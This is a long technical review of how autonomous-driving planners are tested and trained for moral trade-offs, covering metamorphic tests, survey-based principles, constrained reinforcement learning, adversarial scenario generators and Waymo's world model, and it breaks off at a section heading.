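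Asking people does not settle which choice is right either. Mbrice and colleagues also trained a policy on the preferences of human raters, who compared pairs of outcomes. The policy matched the utilitarian key in 42.5% of the test cases, probably fewer than always swerving left would have matched. In about half of the scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties. Only two raters supplied the preferences, so they are weak evidence of what people in general want.

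### Comparing two runs instead of grading one

Metamorphic testing can find faults in a program even when the tester doesn't know the right output. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a known way, runs it again, and checks that the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. Engineers already use the method on driving software, and *AutoMT* (2025) automates it with language-model agents.

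*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to moral choices. The procedure takes a scenario from an existing pool and changes one feature, such as a pedestrian's age, the number of people in a lane, or whether the people are crossing legally. It then runs both versions in a simulator and checks the planner's behaviour against a stated principle. It saves the case if the behaviour violates the principle, and otherwise uses the results to guide the next change.

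This works only if the principles are widely accepted. Tang and colleagues rely mainly on a worldwide survey and a German code of ethics.

### The Moral Machine and the German code

The survey was an online game called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each player saw an automated car in an unavoidable accident and chose which of two groups would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including species, number, age, sex and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

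The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were spared in roughly three choices in four, 49 percentage points more often than older ones. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. The countries formed three clusters with different priorities. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

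The players were volunteers and may not represent their countries. The game also showed them exactly who each person was and who would die, whereas a real car has to estimate both.

The code comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of 14 experts appointed by the German transport minister. Four of its 20 rules bear directly on trade-offs:

- Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance through defensive driving.
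- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between two human lives in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

### Four principles in symbols

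Tang and colleagues turn four principles into relations that a program can check. In each one, s is a scenario and π(s) is how the car drives in it.

**Equal treatment.** If two scenarios differ only in people's protected characteristics, the car should drive the same way in both:

r(s₁) = r(s₂) and p(s₁) ≠ p(s₂) ⇒ π(s₁) = π(s₂).

Here p stands for protected characteristics such as age, gender and skin tone, and r for everything else, such as speed. The principle comes from rule 9 and from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that treats fairness as a core moral value. In practice, the tester has to allow for small random differences between runs.

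**People before animals.** If the car faces a person and an animal, it should be less likely to hit the person:

c(s) = (human, pet) ⇒ Pr[hits human] < Pr[hits pet].

Both the Moral Machine and rule 7 support this. But a planner that avoids both collisions would fail, because the test requires one value to be lower than the other and both would be zero. So the tester must first show that the car cannot avoid both collisions, using a stricter check than the braking-only replay in CARS.

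**Fewer casualties.** If one lane has fewer people in it than the other, the car should cause no more casualties than the number in that lane:

l₁(s) < l₂(s) ⇒ Cas(π(s)) ≤ l₁(s).

This principle comes from the Moral Machine and from the general aim of making roads safer. A planner that always stays in its lane passes whenever the smaller group is ahead, so the tester should also run the scenario with the groups swapped.

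Counting people also ignores how likely each person is to die. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 13,122 written dilemmas that varied this risk along with the size of each group. In some, the car can endanger either four passengers with a 20% chance of death each or two pedestrians with an 80% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 for the passengers and 1.6 for the pedestrians, so endangering the smaller group would double it. GPT-4's choices also depended on age and gender, which the equal-treatment relation forbids.

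**Regard for traffic rules.** If the pedestrians in lane 1 are breaking the rules and those in lane 2 are obeying them, the car should be more likely to hit someone in lane 1:

v₁(s) = true and v₂(s) = false ⇒ Pr₁[hits human] > Pr₂[hits human].

Tang and colleagues base this on a survey in which 86% of respondents chose to drive straight on and hit a girl crossing on red rather than swerve into the next lane and hit an elderly woman crossing on green. But some of them may have been reluctant to swerve, whatever the traffic lights showed. The Moral Machine is better evidence, and its respondents had a moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally that was about equally strong in all three clusters.

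Only the equal-treatment relation compares two scenarios. The other three specify what the car should do in a single scenario, so they define right answers and are only as acceptable as the principles they encode.

### A child, a boar and a car at 100 km/h

Tang and colleagues ran their tests on the driving system built into VTD, a commercial simulator. In one scene, a woman was on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl was in the lane to its left. The car tended to avoid the woman and was more likely to hit the girl. In another scene, a pedestrian and a boar were on the crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian.

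The paper does not report the number of runs or the share that violated each relation, so "more likely" could mean 55% of runs or 95%. The paper also gives no example for the relations on casualties and traffic rules.

To force a collision, the team gave the car a high starting speed, such as 100 km/h. A car would need about 57 metres to stop from that speed, given the brakes and reaction time assumed in the pedestrian-or-car example. A competent planner would not approach an occupied zebra crossing so fast, so the most serious mistake, the speed, has already been made when the test begins. The test may mainly show how the software behaves in a situation its designers never prepared it for.

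The first scene also doesn't prove unequal treatment. Proving it would require a second run with the woman and the girl swapped, which the paper doesn't report. If the car steered left again in that run and hit the woman, it would have driven the same way both times and passed the test.

The result has at least three possible explanations. The car may steer left no matter who is there, because of the road layout or the way it generates candidate paths. It may fail to detect the girl, since research cited by Tang and colleagues found that driving systems' perception models missed children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults. Or the planner may give a child less weight than an adult. The boar result has similar explanations, and a planner that treats all obstacles alike would take whichever path was easier.

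### A control that separates the explanations

A tester can separate these explanations by running the scene many times in both arrangements. Let A be the share of runs that hit the girl when she is on the left, and B the share when she is straight ahead. If every run hits exactly one of the two people, then

effect of being the child = (A + B)/2 − 1/2

effect of position = (A − B)/2.

A car that always steers left has A = 1 and B = 0, so the child effect is zero and the position effect is 1/2. A car that always hits the girl has a child effect of 1/2 and no position effect. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.4, the child effect is 0.15 and the position effect is 0.25. Position matters more here, but the car still hits the girl in 65% of all runs.

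About 85 runs, split evenly between the two arrangements, would give an 80% chance of detecting a child effect of 0.15. If the simulator is deterministic, the tester has to vary the starting distances slightly between runs. As in the tests with blocking cars, the tester needs a control run with the left lane empty.

If there is a child effect, two more experiments can narrow down the cause. The first bypasses the sensors and gives the planner everyone's true position and type. The second also gives the girl an adult's dimensions but keeps the label "child".

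| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Car hits whoever is on the left | Geometry |
| Child effect disappears with true positions and types | Detection failure |
| Child effect remains, but disappears with an adult's dimensions | Planner responds to size |
| Child effect remains even with an adult's dimensions | Planner responds to the label |

Each explanation calls for a different repair. A detection failure can injure children just as a bad weighting can, but engineers would have to fix the perception module, not the planner.

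### When the principles conflict

The survey and the code do not support the same principles.

| Principle | Moral Machine | German code |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Conflicts with a strong preference for the young | Required by rule 9 |
| People before animals | Strong support | Required by rule 7 |
| Fewer casualties | Strong support | Possibly allowed, without offsetting victims |
| Regard for traffic rules | Moderate support | No direct rule |

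Tang and colleagues use the survey to justify sparing more people, but follow the code instead when the survey favours the young. That may be the right choice, but it means their principles are not simply what most people want. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when an automated car sacrifices a child.

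The principles can also conflict. Suppose three people are crossing illegally in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other, and the car must hit either the three or the one. The casualty relation requires it to hit the one person, while the traffic-rule relation requires it to be more likely to hit the three, so no planner can satisfy both. Tang and colleagues avoid such cases by keeping people's other attributes the same when they vary the numbers, but in real traffic those attributes will not always match.

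The German code is least settled on whether a car should minimise the number of victims. The commission argues that programming a car to do so could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so such a rule is in everyone's interest, much like compulsory vaccination. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked plane, where the people on board are already identifiable. Germany's constitutional court has prohibited shooting down such a plane because it would reduce innocent people to mere instruments.

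Equal reduction is a hard condition to meet. Suppose there are 100 emergencies, each with a lone cyclist in one lane and a car carrying two people in the other. The cyclist is straight ahead in half of them, and the car is straight ahead in the rest. A planner that never swerves hits 50 cyclists and 50 cars, which harms 150 people. A planner that always minimises the number of people harmed hits all 100 cyclists. The total falls by a third, but twice as many cyclists are harmed, so the rule is not in the interest of people who mostly cycle.

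The commission also rejects sacrificing one person to save several others. It thinks a different answer may be reasonable when all of them are already in imminent danger, but its members reached no consensus on this.

The casualty relation does not make that distinction. Swerving to avoid three people would sacrifice a fourth who was safe in the next lane, but if the car is already sliding towards all four, steering towards the one may be acceptable. The relation requires the same choice in both cases because the numbers are the same. In a version of the street scene with several pedestrians and one person in the second car, a planner that brakes and hits the pedestrians could fail the relation while respecting the German position. A tester should therefore record who would be in danger if the car only braked, and report the two kinds of case separately.

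### Do dilemmas distract from everyday driving?

Many researchers think that forced dilemmas, often called trolley problems, get too much attention. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues object in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) that such cases rarely happen, while everyday conflicts between safety, efficiency and traffic rules are neglected. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević argues in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* that accidents often begin with low-stakes decisions, such as not quite stopping at a stop sign. If so, better everyday driving would prevent many emergencies.

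Suryana and colleagues tested their framework on the case from their study of weights, a slow cyclist whom the car may not legally overtake. The framework gives the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver each a score from 0 to 1, and triggers a new plan when any score falls below 0.7. In simulation, the car took 35 seconds to reach its goal without the framework. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and arrived in 18 seconds. The driver's score starts to fall after ten seconds close behind the cyclist, so an engineer's estimate of human patience determined when the car broke the rule.

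Experts seem to accept some rule-breaking of this kind. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists and sorted the reasons they gave into 13 categories, including fairness, comfort and efficiency. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules when a car overtakes a cyclist. One pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might never move.

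Agreement about everyday cases would help testers, but the evidence for it is mixed. For *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with philosophy degrees to rate short stories about driving, such as one about a parent who meets a yellow light on the way to school. The stories varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and the outcome. All three affected the ratings, and obeying the rules mattered most, raising them by 2.73 points on a ten-point scale. Participants' preferred ethical theory made no significant difference to how much each factor counted. Individuals still disagreed, with more variation within each school of thought than between schools, although NC State's press release says they all reached the same conclusions.

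*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a different pattern when it showed slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 professional ethicists, as text or as video. The driver's character mattered most, at 2.39 points, while obeying the rules made almost no difference overall because the two formats had opposite effects. People who watched the videos rated rule-keeping 1.66 points higher than rule-breaking, but people who read the text rated it 1.37 points lower. If a survey's format can reverse people's views on traffic rules, surveys are an unreliable basis for the traffic-rule relation. The drivers in both studies were also human, and a planner has no obvious equivalent of a caring or abusive parent.

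Awad and colleagues answer the objection that dilemmas are rare by arguing that society still has to agree in advance how cars should handle them. Rare cases can also reveal priorities that don't show in routine driving. Suppose one planner gives equal weight to pedestrians and people in other cars, while another gives the people in cars ten times as much weight. On a clear road, every risk is close to zero, so both planners drive the same way. If braking would leave a pedestrian with a risk of 0.20 and swerving would leave another car's occupants with a risk of 0.18, the first planner swerves and the second brakes.

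This is a good reason to test dilemmas, but not to neglect ordinary driving, which also distributes small risks among road users. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and passes a cyclist every ten miles, each time 20 centimetres too close. If passing that close adds a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury, it would cause two extra serious injuries a year on average. If trade-off scenarios occur once every 100 million miles, the fleet would also meet an average of two a year.

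Metamorphic tests can cover both ordinary driving and emergencies because they do not need a crash. For example, if a child replaces an adult at the kerb, the car should leave at least as much room as before and pass no faster. A tester can check this at normal speeds, and a planner that fails may well give children less protection than adults in an emergency.

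## Training driving policies on rare, high-risk events: EthicAR and two alternatives

When a test shows that a planner handles trade-offs badly, engineers can edit the rules of a classical planner but must retrain a learned policy. Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because it learns little from events that almost never happen. EthicAR, a policy developed at the Technical University of Dresden, limits the risk it may impose and replays dangerous moments more often during training. Two alternatives are the Ethical Decision Head, which learns from human preferences, and VILTA, which uses an AI model to create hazards while the policy trains. None of the three trains a policy on full traffic simulations of forced trade-offs, so each offers only part of the method needed.

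### Why rare events have little influence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its average reward. Suppose a policy must hit either a pedestrian or a car once in 100,000 simulated drives, and loses 15 points for the pedestrian or 10 for the car. Learning to hit the car instead of the pedestrian would raise the average by only 0.00005 points per drive. Slightly smoother braking on every drive could easily raise it more.

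Rare events are also hard to learn from because ordinary driving adds noise. Training averages over a batch of samples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) considers the case in which only a share p of the samples involves danger and the contributions of the rest average out to zero. If individual contributions are about equally large in both groups, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/p times what it would be if the learner ignored the ordinary samples. When one sample in 1,000 is dangerous, the learner therefore needs at least 1,000 times as many samples for the same precision. The problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because p falls.

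One remedy is to train on near misses as well as crashes. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and that training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track, though it doesn't define "safety performance". Near misses also include a response that avoided a crash. A policy facing a trade-off has no such example to learn from and can only compare bad outcomes.

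### Putting a price on risk

Constrained reinforcement learning scores what the policy should achieve separately from the harm it may cause. At each step t, the policy receives a reward r_t, for example for progress, and a cost c_t, for example for risk. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The expected totals for a policy π are

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] and D(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t],

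and training looks for the policy with the highest J(π) for which D(π) ≤ η, where η is the cost limit.

In practice, training turns the limit into a price. It maximises

J(π) − λ(D(π) − η),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points that one unit of cost is worth. A simple way to adjust it after each round is

λ ← max(0, λ + s(D(π) − η)),

where s sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 0.6, a current cost of 1.0 and s = 0.5, λ rises by 0.2. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist gains 2 points of reward but adds 0.5 to the cost. The policy gains by overtaking while λ is below 4 and loses by it when λ is higher. Once the cost falls below the limit, λ falls too.

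However, the limit applies to the average cost over all drives. A policy with a cost of 0.5 in 99 out of 100 drives and 10.5 in the other still averages 0.6. It could therefore impose very high risks in rare trade-offs without exceeding the limit.

### How EthicAR learns

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) takes EthicAR's cost function from the Munich planner. The function adds up the average risk, the differences between people's risks and the worst possible harm, each with a weight of 3.33, but leaves out the planner's responsibility discount and maximum acceptable risk. A "selfish" version for comparison counts only the risk to the ego vehicle.

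Unlike the Munich planner, EthicAR has only one injury curve in its published settings. A pedestrian still gets a higher harm value than a driver in the same collision because of the difference in mass, but the model does not account for the pedestrian's lack of protection.

The collision probability is also approximate. If the outlines of the ego vehicle and another road user overlap at some moment on their expected paths, the formula gives

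P = e^(−d²/2),

where d is the distance between their expected positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. P is 1 at d = 0 and about 0.14 at d = 2. If the outlines don't overlap, P is zero, so passing 20 centimetres from a cyclist costs nothing as long as the expected paths stay clear of each other.

EthicAR stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. The networks predict how much reward and cost will follow each moment, and the prediction errors δ_r and δ_c measure how wrong they were. Each moment's priority is

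p = w_r|δ_r| + w_c|δ_c|,

with more weight on whichever error is larger. If a sudden hazard produces a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the priority is 3.4. An uneventful moment with two errors of 0.5 has a priority of 0.5. If sampling is proportional to priority, the policy trains on the hazard 6.8 times as often.

Prioritised replay corrects for oversampling by giving the oversampled moments less weight, and by the end of training this cancels their extra influence on the average. It therefore makes the estimate of a rare event's effect more precise without making the event count for more. It also cannot replay events that never occurred in training, but a scenario generator could supply them.

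The policy controls the car on two levels. The decision level chooses a sideways position, a speed and a planning time of up to two seconds. The execution level turns these into a smooth path and steers the car along it. The policy has a memory of recent moments and receives the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. Its inputs don't distinguish lorries from small cars, although the harm formula depends on mass.

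### What the experiments found

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. Training lasted 1.5 million steps, which at a tenth of a second each is about 42 hours of driving. That is far too little to expect to encounter a trade-off that occurs once in 100 million miles.

The comparison included one version without prioritised replay, one without memory, and one with a fixed risk penalty instead of the constraint. A standard policy had no risk term. The table gives average risks, and the cost limit of 0.6 applies only to the three constrained designs.

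| Policy | Risk to the ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Fixed penalty, selfish | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Fixed penalty, ethical | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Constraint without memory, ethical | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Constraint without prioritised replay, ethical | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The full ethical version did best on both measures. But the fixed penalty achieved almost three quarters of the reduction in risk to others, and penalising only the ego vehicle's risk worked nearly as well. As with the Munich planner, most of the benefit comes from considering risk at all. The constraint was no better than the fixed penalty unless the policy had both memory and prioritised replay. Only the complete EthicAR met the limit of 1.0 in training.

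Li and Okhrin report that a stricter limit lowered risk in both versions, but their figures support this only for the ethical one. The ethical version's risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071 as the limit went from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.6. The selfish version's risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157, then fell to 0.099. At the strictest limit, the ethical result had a standard deviation of 0.074, larger than its mean.

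These values are useful only for comparison. Taken literally, 0.398 would mean about a 40% chance of serious injury, which is implausible for everyday traffic. The experiments also measured risk with the same formula that EthicAR learned to minimise, so errors in that formula would not show up in the results.

### Waiting behind a cyclist

In one test scenario, the ego vehicle follows a cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction, and dense traffic fills the oncoming lane. The time to collision with the cyclist is 3.2 seconds at the start. The trade-off is an everyday one between the delay of staying behind and the risk that overtaking poses to the cyclist and the oncoming drivers.

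The standard policy steers sideways until its path no longer meets the cyclist's. The time to collision becomes infinite, and the policy starts to overtake with very little room. The version without memory and the one without prioritised replay attempt similarly risky overtakes. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist, and the highest risk it imposes on others remains around 0.1.

In a similar situation, the ethical framework by Suryana and colleagues made the car overtake rather than stay behind once the driver's estimated patience ran out. EthicAR counts delay only in its reward, so the cost limit determines how much risk the policy may take to save time. Because waiting was safe for everyone, this case does not show what EthicAR would do in the street scene, where every manoeuvre endangers somebody.

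### Two raters and 200 cases

The Ethical Decision Head is the policy that Mbrice and colleagues trained on two raters' preferences. It takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either stays on course or swerves left or right. Of the 200 written dilemmas, 160 served for training and 40 for testing. A reward model R learned to predict which of two outcomes the raters would prefer:

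P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

For example, a score difference of 2 means an 88% chance of preferring A. The learned score made up 70% of the reward, and hand-written safety rules the other 30%.

The policy's match with the utilitarian answer key rose from 42.5% to 90.3% when Mbrice and colleagues trained it on a hand-designed reward alone, without the preferences. They used the Kantian version, whose correct answer never changes, only to check that the training software worked.

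Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the policy learned these preferences. A technical failure may explain at least part of the policy's behavior. The policy did swerve right, but it never swerved left in the 200 cases, although left was the correct utilitarian answer in half of them. A dislike of swerving would not explain that difference, though a preference for self-sacrifice might if self-sacrifice usually meant swerving right. They also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences.

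The 42.5% score is 17 correct answers out of 40, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 58%. The 90.3% was a peak during training and must come from some other calculation, because a score on 40 cases can only be a multiple of 2.5%. The gap between the two scores is probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few test cases. Such a small experiment can show that a learned reward may depart from a written rule, but not how the policy would respond to each of the 40 numbers that describe a case.

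Each case is also a single decision, so the policy cannot learn to slow down beforehand. EthicAR learns from whole sequences and can.

### An AI adversary in the training loop

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new hazards as the policy trains. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that handles images and text, to edit another car's trajectory in the CARLA simulator. The system picks the car nearest to the ego vehicle and uses a fixed rule to choose its dangerous manoeuvre. For instance, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the next lane cuts in. Gemini then changes the car's ordinary predicted path to carry out the manoeuvre. Further steps smooth the path and make sure a car could drive it.

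Editing the original paths worked better than asking Gemini to write new ones from scratch. In 100 sampled cases, the edited paths came closer to the ego vehicle than the originals did. The paths written from scratch were varied but came no closer than the originals.

Training alternated between hard and normal scenarios. The table gives averages over three simulated towns. CAT is an older method whose attackers come from a motion-prediction model, and VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards.

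| Policy | Crash rate, hard scenarios | Crash rate, normal scenarios | Collisions per km, normal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILTA | 34% | 21% | 4.8 |
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 57% | 29% | 1.6 |

VILTA had the lowest crash rates, but in normal traffic it had three times as many collisions per kilometre as CAT, and its average collision speed was nearly twice as high. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that VILTA improves safety without harming ordinary driving. The hard test scenarios also gave VILTA's policy an advantage, because VILTA's own editor created them.

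The reward in VILTA depends on distance to other vehicles, not injury, and only one car attacks at a time. VILTA can therefore supply hazards during training, but a tester would need to add a second road user and a measure of harm to train on trade-offs.

### Overcautious driving

Training on trade-off scenarios can teach a policy to drive too slowly. If every manoeuvre in a scenario ends in a collision with the same penalty, the policy can improve its reward mainly by avoiding such scenarios. Slowing down beside parked vans is sensible, but a policy that drives very slowly on every street is of little use.

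In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with unrealistic attackers. A policy trained on crude rule-based attacks crashed in 33% of adversarial tests, compared with 44% for one trained only on recordings. But it drove about a third slower and completed 50% of its route on average, compared with 62% for the recordings-only policy. Their own generator, SAGE, starts with realistic behaviour and gradually makes it more aggressive. The policy trained with SAGE crashed in 31% of tests, completed 69% of its route and drove slightly faster than the recordings-only policy.

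*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead removed nearly all scenarios that a rule-based expert could not survive, which made up about 4% of the original generator's output. Removing them lowered the crash rate in normal traffic from 16.0% to 14.8%. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that a few unsolvable scenarios do harm. The filter would also remove trade-offs in which the expert crashes.

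A better approach for trade-offs is to make the cost reflect injury, so that the manoeuvres get different scores, and to pair each trade-off with a nearly identical scene that has a safe way out, so that the policy benefits from checking whether the next lane is free. Using a smaller share of hard scenes can also reduce collisions. In VILTA's hard tests, collisions fell from 18.1 to 5.3 per kilometre when training used one hard scenario for every eight normal ones instead of one for every two.

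### Testing with a different generator

A policy can also learn patterns that are specific to the generator used to train it. If a generator always places an occupied car beside the ego vehicle when a pedestrian steps out, the policy may learn to brake in its lane without checking whether the next lane is empty. It would do well on new scenes from the same generator but, on a real road, hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by changing lanes.

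Nie and colleagues looked for such overfitting by testing policies on scenes from two generators.

| Policy trained on | Collision rate, CAT scenes | Collision rate, rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CAT scenes | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based scenes | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| SAGE scenes | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Recordings only | 45.4% | 46.1% |

The policies trained on CAT scenes and rule-based scenes each did best on their own generator's test, so the winner depends on which test is used. The SAGE policy came second on both, which is better evidence of general skill than either first place because it had trained on neither generator's scenes.

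New roads alone do not solve the problem. ScenGE's retrained policy crashed in only 3.1% of runs on new routes, but it had trained on the same eight types of scenario. *Adv-BMT* (2025) describes tests on 100 unmodified Waymo recordings and 100 collision scenes from the generator used in training. The recordings are a useful check on ordinary driving, but they are unlikely to contain a trade-off. The experiments in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) go further by testing whether a policy's gains carry over to varied attacks and to rare events from real traffic.

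For trade-offs, the test generator should use different recordings, a different trajectory model and a different search method from the training generator. Two generators that share a trajectory model may leave out the same human behaviour, such as a pedestrian freezing in the road. Developers should also keep the test scenes out of the training loop. Once they retrain a policy on its test failures, they need new scenes to find out whether it has improved generally. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test facility, describes a related "seesaw problem" in which training fixes one fault, and then another side of it or an entirely new fault appears.

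### When the harm weights are wrong

EthicAR's reward function deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the speed. A gentle bump against a bicycle therefore reduces the reward more than a violent crash into a car, although the separate risk cost does depend on speed. Leaving the road also loses 15 points. Li and Okhrin set these values by hand. Training optimizes the policy for the reward and cost it is given, so it cannot reveal that one of the values is wrong.

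An engineer can change the Munich planner's weights and see the effect at once. Changing the weights used to train a policy usually means training it again, because they have shaped thousands of network parameters. The developer should therefore publish these weights with the policy and train several versions with different plausible values. If the versions endanger different people in the same scene, the choice of whom to endanger depends more on the weights than on the situation.

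The test also needs a separate harm model from the one used in training. Suppose braking leaves a pedestrian with a risk of 0.20, and swerving leaves a motorcyclist with a risk of 0.30, which the training model underestimates as 0.15. The policy learns to swerve. A test using the same model would record a 0.05 reduction in risk, when swerving actually increases it by 0.10. Even a second model can share the first one's assumptions. For example, both might calculate risk only from the car's perspective, an approach that Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise.

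## Waymo: generated scenarios and what happened on the road

University researchers developed most of the generators and tests described so far, and few had a commercial fleet to compare their results with. Waymo has both a scenario generator and a large fleet. It also publishes some of its safety research, and US regulators publish documents about its failures. These sources show roughly what an operator can establish in simulation and what it finds out only on the road.

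### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated sensor data for street scenes. A world model predicts how a scene will change over time and in response to actions. Waymo started with Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images.

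Because Genie 3 was trained on much more than driving recordings, Waymo can use it to simulate situations its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can specify driving actions that send the ego vehicle along a different path from the recorded one, for instance to check whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can specify a scene layout, which sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can use text to change the weather or the time of day, or to describe a whole new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data.

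These controls would cover much of what a trade-off test needs. In the street scene, an engineer could use the layout to place the pedestrian and the second car, then simulate braking and swerving from the same starting point. The engineer would have to make sure the pedestrian behaves consistently in both runs, because a generative model can continue the same scene in different ways. However, none of the examples Waymo describes involves a choice between two people, and Waymo doesn't mention a measure of injury in the announcement.

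It also contains no benchmark results. Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic but gives no figures for how closely they match real sensor data or how often its software drives the same way in a generated scene as in the real one, and convincing videos are weak evidence of either.

### From trajectories to sensor data

STRIVE, DiffScene and most of their successors generate trajectories. The simulator gives the planner every road user's position and speed directly, so the test leaves out perception or replaces it with a simple model of sensor errors. Tests that use generated sensor data cover perception and planning together, and end-to-end systems need such data.

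The difference matters most when something hides a person. In a trajectory simulator, the tester has to write a rule for when the pedestrian between the vans becomes visible. With generated images, the software may first have to recognise a person from a few pixels of a shoe or the top of a head. A child behind a van may come into view later than an adult, which leaves the car less time to react.

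Sensor data also makes failures harder to interpret, because a crash may come from perception, from the planner, or from a flaw in the generated images that no real camera would produce. Harm is also harder to measure. A trajectory simulator uses exact positions to calculate whether two road users collide and at what speed. Video doesn't include those positions, so the tester needs a separate layout that matches it. If a pedestrian's position in the images is half a metre away from their position in the layout, the software could steer correctly around the pedestrian in the images and still register a collision.

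### Two open systems

Two papers from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI describe similar systems in more detail than Waymo does. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues generate the trajectories before the images. A diffusion model generates possible paths for one vehicle in a nuScenes recording. A scoring function rewards close encounters with the ego vehicle and penalises collisions and leaving the road. The system adds noise to the best paths, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and scores the results again. After several rounds, a video model renders the highest-scoring scene for six cameras. Leaving rendering until the end saves computing time because rendering is the step that uses the most.

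Challenger keeps a scene only if the attacker hits nothing and the ego vehicle could safely follow its recorded path. Like STRIVE's filter, this rule excludes scenes with trade-offs. Xu and colleagues report that the scenes significantly raised the collision rates of four end-to-end models, and that scenes that made one model fail often made others fail too.

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues) presents a closed-loop simulator with 300 scenarios of eight types, inspired by the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP. A user describes a hazard in words, GPT-4o sets its size and path, and other models create a 3D object. The system inserts the object into a reconstruction of one of 47 nuScenes scenes.

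The reconstructions use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. Waymo points out that such images degrade when the ego vehicle strays far from the recorded route. Gen-NCAP reduces the problem with a video model that repairs each image before the driving model receives it. The repairs lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of images, by 29.49. The repaired images therefore look more like real ones overall, but a driving model may still react to them differently than it would on the road.

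Gen-NCAP also scores how bad a collision is. A run without a collision gets 100 points, and any other run gets

100 / (1 + k · s · v),

where k is a weight for the type of object, s is the object's volume and v is the ego vehicle's speed at impact. Using volume causes a problem for trade-offs. A car takes up about 12 cubic metres and a pedestrian about 0.6. At 10 m/s, with k = 0.1 for both, hitting the car scores 7.7 and hitting the pedestrian scores 62.5. The weight for pedestrians has to be more than 20 times the weight for cars before hitting the pedestrian counts as worse. The formula also ignores the other party's speed, so an ego vehicle that has stopped when an oncoming car hits it scores 100.

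The score nonetheless put VAD first among the four driving models tested, although DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate. As with STRIVE's retuned planner, which software does best can depend on whether collisions are counted or weighed. Further training on Gen-NCAP scenes reduced VAD's collision rate by 5% on a separate benchmark.

### Replaying fatal crashes

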